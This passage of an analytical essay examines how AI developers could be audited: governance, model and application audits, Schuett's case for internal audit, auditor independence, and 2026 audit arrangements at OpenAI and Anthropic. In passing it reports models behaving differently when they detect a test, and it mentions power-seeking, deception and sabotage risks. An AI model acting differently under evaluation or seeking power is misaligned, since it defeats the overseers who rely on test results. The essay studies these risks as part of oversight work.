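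| Application | A product's purpose, legality and effects on people | Often only inputs, outputs and public information | The public, at least in summary |

The model audit is the least familiar of the three, because auditors must test a system without knowing how people will use it. Mökander and colleagues suggest starting with performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how easily someone can extract private training data. For truthfulness, they mention TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas. A good score would not show that the model is truthful about a specialised subject, and a test may not measure what people mean by "truthful". Some harms, such as unjust discrimination, depend so much on context that auditors can assess them properly only in a particular product.

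The audits are meant to inform one another. Imagine that Tarn, the invented AI company, sells access to its model to a firm that makes a tool for answering questions about medicines. Tarn's governance auditors check that it has decided which uses to allow and who is responsible for them. The model auditors find that the model often gets drug doses wrong. The firm's application auditors read that report and check whether the tool passes questions about doses to a pharmacist. After launch, the tool's logs show that some bad answers still get through. Tarn can use the logs to retrain the model and update its documentation, and the governance auditors check at their next audit that it has a procedure for doing so.

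In these terms, AstraZeneca had only a governance audit. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for developers of language models, and use application audits more selectively. They based the design on more than 20 interviews and a review of 126 documents, but did not test it on a model.

They also want outsiders to carry out all three audits. They use "internal audit" here much as the profession does, but find it insufficient. Internal auditors have better access, but they may collude with colleagues, and executives under competitive pressure may ignore advice that threatens the business. External auditors, however, need the developer's cooperation to get the access and technical knowledge the work requires.

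Mökander and colleagues list several bodies that could do the auditing, including private firms, government agencies, industry bodies and non-profits. A private firm may be quick to adopt new methods, but it depends on the goodwill of the developers who pay it. A government agency would be more independent, though it might delay releases and discourage innovation. Mökander and colleagues don't settle which body should do the auditing or how to make developers act on the findings.

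## Does corporate audit practice transfer to AI?

Schuett (2023, revised 2024) makes the fullest argument for bringing corporate internal audit into AI companies. Schuett wants every frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, to have an internal audit function. This function would look for weaknesses in how the company manages risk, give directors more accurate information, and give employees a place to raise concerns.

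### What internal auditors would do at an AI developer

Much of a developer's knowledge about risk comes from tests of its own models, which can mislead. The company may never test for a particular ability, or a laboratory result may not hold in the real world. The people who build a model often test it too, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Most tests also show what a model does but not why. Schuett suggests that internal auditors examine how the company chooses its tests, find out which tests other developers run, and challenge biased readings of the results. They could also hire outsiders to attack the company's computer security.

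Some boards have real power over AI releases, and they need this information to learn when something is wrong. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. OpenAI has since restructured, and a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can now halt a model's release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group has found only limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to carry out its oversight role.

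An employee may be the first to notice that a model is dangerous. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model seeks power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal auditors, who could take the case to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer could show them confidential material that might be dangerous to publish.

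Companies have audited their computer systems for decades, and Schuett treats AI audits as a branch of that work. Studies suggest that these older audits can improve information security. They work best when auditors have an established method, enough time, a clear scope, and support from management. AI developers may struggle to provide any of these. For internal audit to make AI safer, auditors must also stay independent and get evidence they can trust, and the board must act on what they find.

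### Independence from the people who run the company

Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, whatever the formal reporting lines. Managers at an AI developer would have strong reasons to try. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and repeating the work could have taken weeks or months more.

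Schuett replies that delay can be in the company's interest, and points to the $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak support because investors punished an embarrassing public error, whereas many of the dangers that concern Schuett would fall on people outside the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers, cites the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of how auditors can lose their independence when they earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron fits this explanation imperfectly. It supplied only a small share of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, but it mattered much more to the office that handled the account. Andersen also sold Enron consulting and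 internal audit services. Even a large audit firm with many clients can therefore come under pressure from a single client.

Internal auditors have only one client, so the profession protects their independence mainly by giving the board control over who leads the audit function. Pay can still tie auditors to the company's success. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, a job advertisement online in July 2026, offers a senior internal auditor $342,000 to $380,000 plus equity. The equity would give that auditor a financial interest in a launch that an unwelcome finding might delay. By contrast, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company among the requirements for outside evaluators.

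To guard against capture, Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, independent teams that attack the model, and ethics boards. This is sensible, but needing these checks means that internal audit cannot guarantee its own independence.

### Criteria for a field without agreed standards

Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards. Schuett concedes that no internal audit method for frontier AI existed, that one would be hard to write without agreed good practice in AI safety, and that it might quickly become outdated.

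Companies' own safety frameworks fill part of the gap. By the time of Schuett's revision, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one that committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so staff have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is following its framework in substance or only completing the formal steps. Even without a complete theory of AI risk, auditors can check whether the company ran a promised test on the version it released.

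Internal auditors at an AI company would find it much harder to dispute a judgement that safeguards were adequate than to report that a test was never done. Suppose the company promises adequate safeguards against customers who want to use its AI to break into computer networks. Its chief audit executive (CAE) can report that nobody tested the safeguards. But if the team did test them and they failed once in 200 attempts, the CAE has no agreed standard for whether that is too often.

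A company's framework may also leave out some risks. Brundage and colleagues examined how well the policies of leading developers covered four kinds of risk. The policies fully covered information security, but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An auditor who relied only on these policies could miss a serious risk because the company had never promised to manage it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply regulations and good industry practice as well, and to choose their own measures when the company's are poor.

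Another proposal partly addresses the problem of audits going out of date. Each report would state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and those conclusions would lapse when an assumption stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Internal auditors are well placed to do this because they are in the company all year and can learn of a change before the public does.

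### Evidence that auditors can trust and understand

Few people know both AI and internal auditing. Schuett recommends hiring some auditors and training them in AI, and hiring some AI governance specialists and training them in audit. OpenAI mostly takes the first approach in its advertisement. It seeks applicants with at least 12 to 15 years of experience in fields such as technology audit and cybersecurity, but accepts those who can quickly learn about AI risks and AI-assisted auditing.

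Even a skilled auditor may not be able to trust a model's test results. A company's accounts stay the same when an auditor opens them, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Schuett treated this as a future possibility. Gadinis (2026) says in *Berkeley Law professor*, an opinion article for Fortune, that Anthropic has since warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test.

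Company records may have gaps too. Gadinis cites two more warnings in Anthropic's prospectus: the company's monitoring does not cover every deployment, and it may lose sight of its own processes as its model Claude writes most of its code. Auditors usually reconstruct decisions from documents and interviews, which is difficult if no employee fully understands how a piece of software was developed.

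Internal audit is still useful despite these problems, because its job is to tell the board how far to trust management's claims. Suppose Tarn's researchers rate the risk of deception as low after a test that the model may have recognised. The CAE cannot say how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test, but can find out whether the researchers looked for signs of recognition and warn the board if they did not. Schuett adds that auditors with enough technical skill could test models for deception themselves. But if every available test has the same weakness, the directors will learn only that nobody knows how dangerous the model is, and they will still have to decide whether to release it.

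### When informing the board is not enough

A board can receive an accurate warning and ignore it. Directors may share the executives' ambitions, or fear that a competitor will release a similar model first. The people the model could harm usually have no say in the decision and may never see the audit report.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied audit systems in areas such as finance, health and the environment. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make those who build and use algorithms accountable, and that outsiders need institutions that let them take part effectively. *AI auditing* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024) examined audits by regulators, journalists, academics, consultants and others, and found that only some of them led to accountability. Outside audits can also fail to produce accountability, because publishing a finding does not force a company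 to act on it.

Schuett agrees that developers should not "grade their own homework" and expects regulation to become necessary eventually, possibly including a requirement to have an internal audit function. On this view, internal audit is one check among several, and it can make outside checks more useful by telling the board whether managers have fixed the problems outsiders found.

Outsiders have often lacked the access that employees have. In autumn 2026, Anthropic began giving some of them both access and the freedom to publish. Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received company laptops, office space and internal tools (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, InternetUA). METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto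 them, but it can require METR to remove material in narrow categories such as customer data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to government examiners working inside large banks.

Unlike a bank, however, which does not choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR. Its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture poses a further difficulty because Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should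 report it. For now, the arrangement depends on terms that Anthropic has agreed to, much as an internal audit function depends on the powers its board grants.

### Comfort and the limits of the financial analogy

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubts that even financial audits mainly uncover wrongdoing. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, summarises Power's view that financial auditing is a "ritual of verification", in which auditors examine possible fraud but mainly provide comfort. Mökander draws the fairly hopeful lesson that, although no audit can remove every risk from AI, regular and open procedures might help people with conflicting interests trust one another.

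That trust is valuable only if the company deserves it. Schuett mentions Power's concern that looking audited can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than the substance of the audit. But Schuett also tells developers that the first to set up an internal audit function would probably get most of the publicity benefits. A company could get that publicity just by announcing the function, before the auditors had examined anything. Mökander similarly reports that box-ticking audits of workplace safety can create a false sense of security and make accidents more likely.

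Mökander also warns that the analogy between financial and AI audits "only goes so far", because people may carry unexamined assumptions from one field to the other. The article's history of auditing suggests where this could happen. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. The investors who relied on the audit also stood to lose money, whereas many people at risk from AI have no such relationship with the developer.

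Early financial audits checked past transactions against a fixed baseline, whereas a safety auditor has to consider what a model might do in a new situation. Modern audits differ less from safety audits, because since the 1980s auditors have also examined the processes that protect a company from future losses. Schuett's proposal is closer to this later practice than to checking the accounts.

Brundage and colleagues borrow selectively from financial auditing. They value its procedures for letting outsiders see sensitive information, its rules on conflicts of interest, and its practice of both checking particular claims and examining a company's internal controls. Managers write a company's financial statements, and auditors check them against the underlying records. The same approach could work for a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and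 tests. An auditor could take Tarn's claim that its model gives little help with break-ins, trace it to the test logs, and examine the process that produced them.

Financial auditors also distinguish mistakes from fraud, and Brundage and colleagues build this distinction into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues place METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models at this level, which they regard as the best of current practice. At the second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and examine risks across the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

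The levels might reduce what financial auditors call the expectations gap. The public tends to think a clean audit guarantees that there was no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would supervise AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from the plan. Brundage and colleagues do acknowledge, though, that conflicts of interest have persisted in finance even after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American law that followed Enron's collapse.

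### Internal audit at AI developers in late 2026

Schuett wrote that, based on public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting for one. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company that has long had a corporate internal audit department.

OpenAI's advertisement describes a team that is building internal audit "from the ground up" and will provide both independent assurance and advice. Its work on AI includes model governance, the origin and quality of data, monitoring, and human oversight. This is close to what Schuett wanted, although the advertisement does not mention tests for dangerous abilities or OpenAI's own safety framework. The auditor will work in the finance department and help report to executives, regulators and the board, but the advertisement does not specify who can appoint or dismiss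 the head of audit. A second OpenAI advertisement, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, covers more traditional subjects such as payroll, tax and purchasing.

Anthropic had a Head of Internal Audit position by April 2026, when its job listing *Head of IT SOX* was online. "SOX" is short for the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which requires public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The Head of IT SOX would make sure that the computer systems behind Anthropic's accounts are reliable, which has little to do with whether Claude is safe. The same person would also design controls and test them, and so would be checking their own work.

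Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public affect whom an internal auditor would serve. Under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. The directors it elects may find it easier than most to act on a warning that would cost money. But the company's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a director, so private meetings between the head of internal audit and the other directors would matter a great deal.

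The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic has applied to list, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it.

The European Union has gone further for AI. Its AI Act contains no rules on internal audit, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, does cover assurance to the board. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and divides responsibility much as the Three Lines Model does. In the third line, someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function or an equivalent, gives the board or another independent body assurance that the company's risk management is adequate. A signatory could not meet this requirement with an audit team that checks only the accounts.
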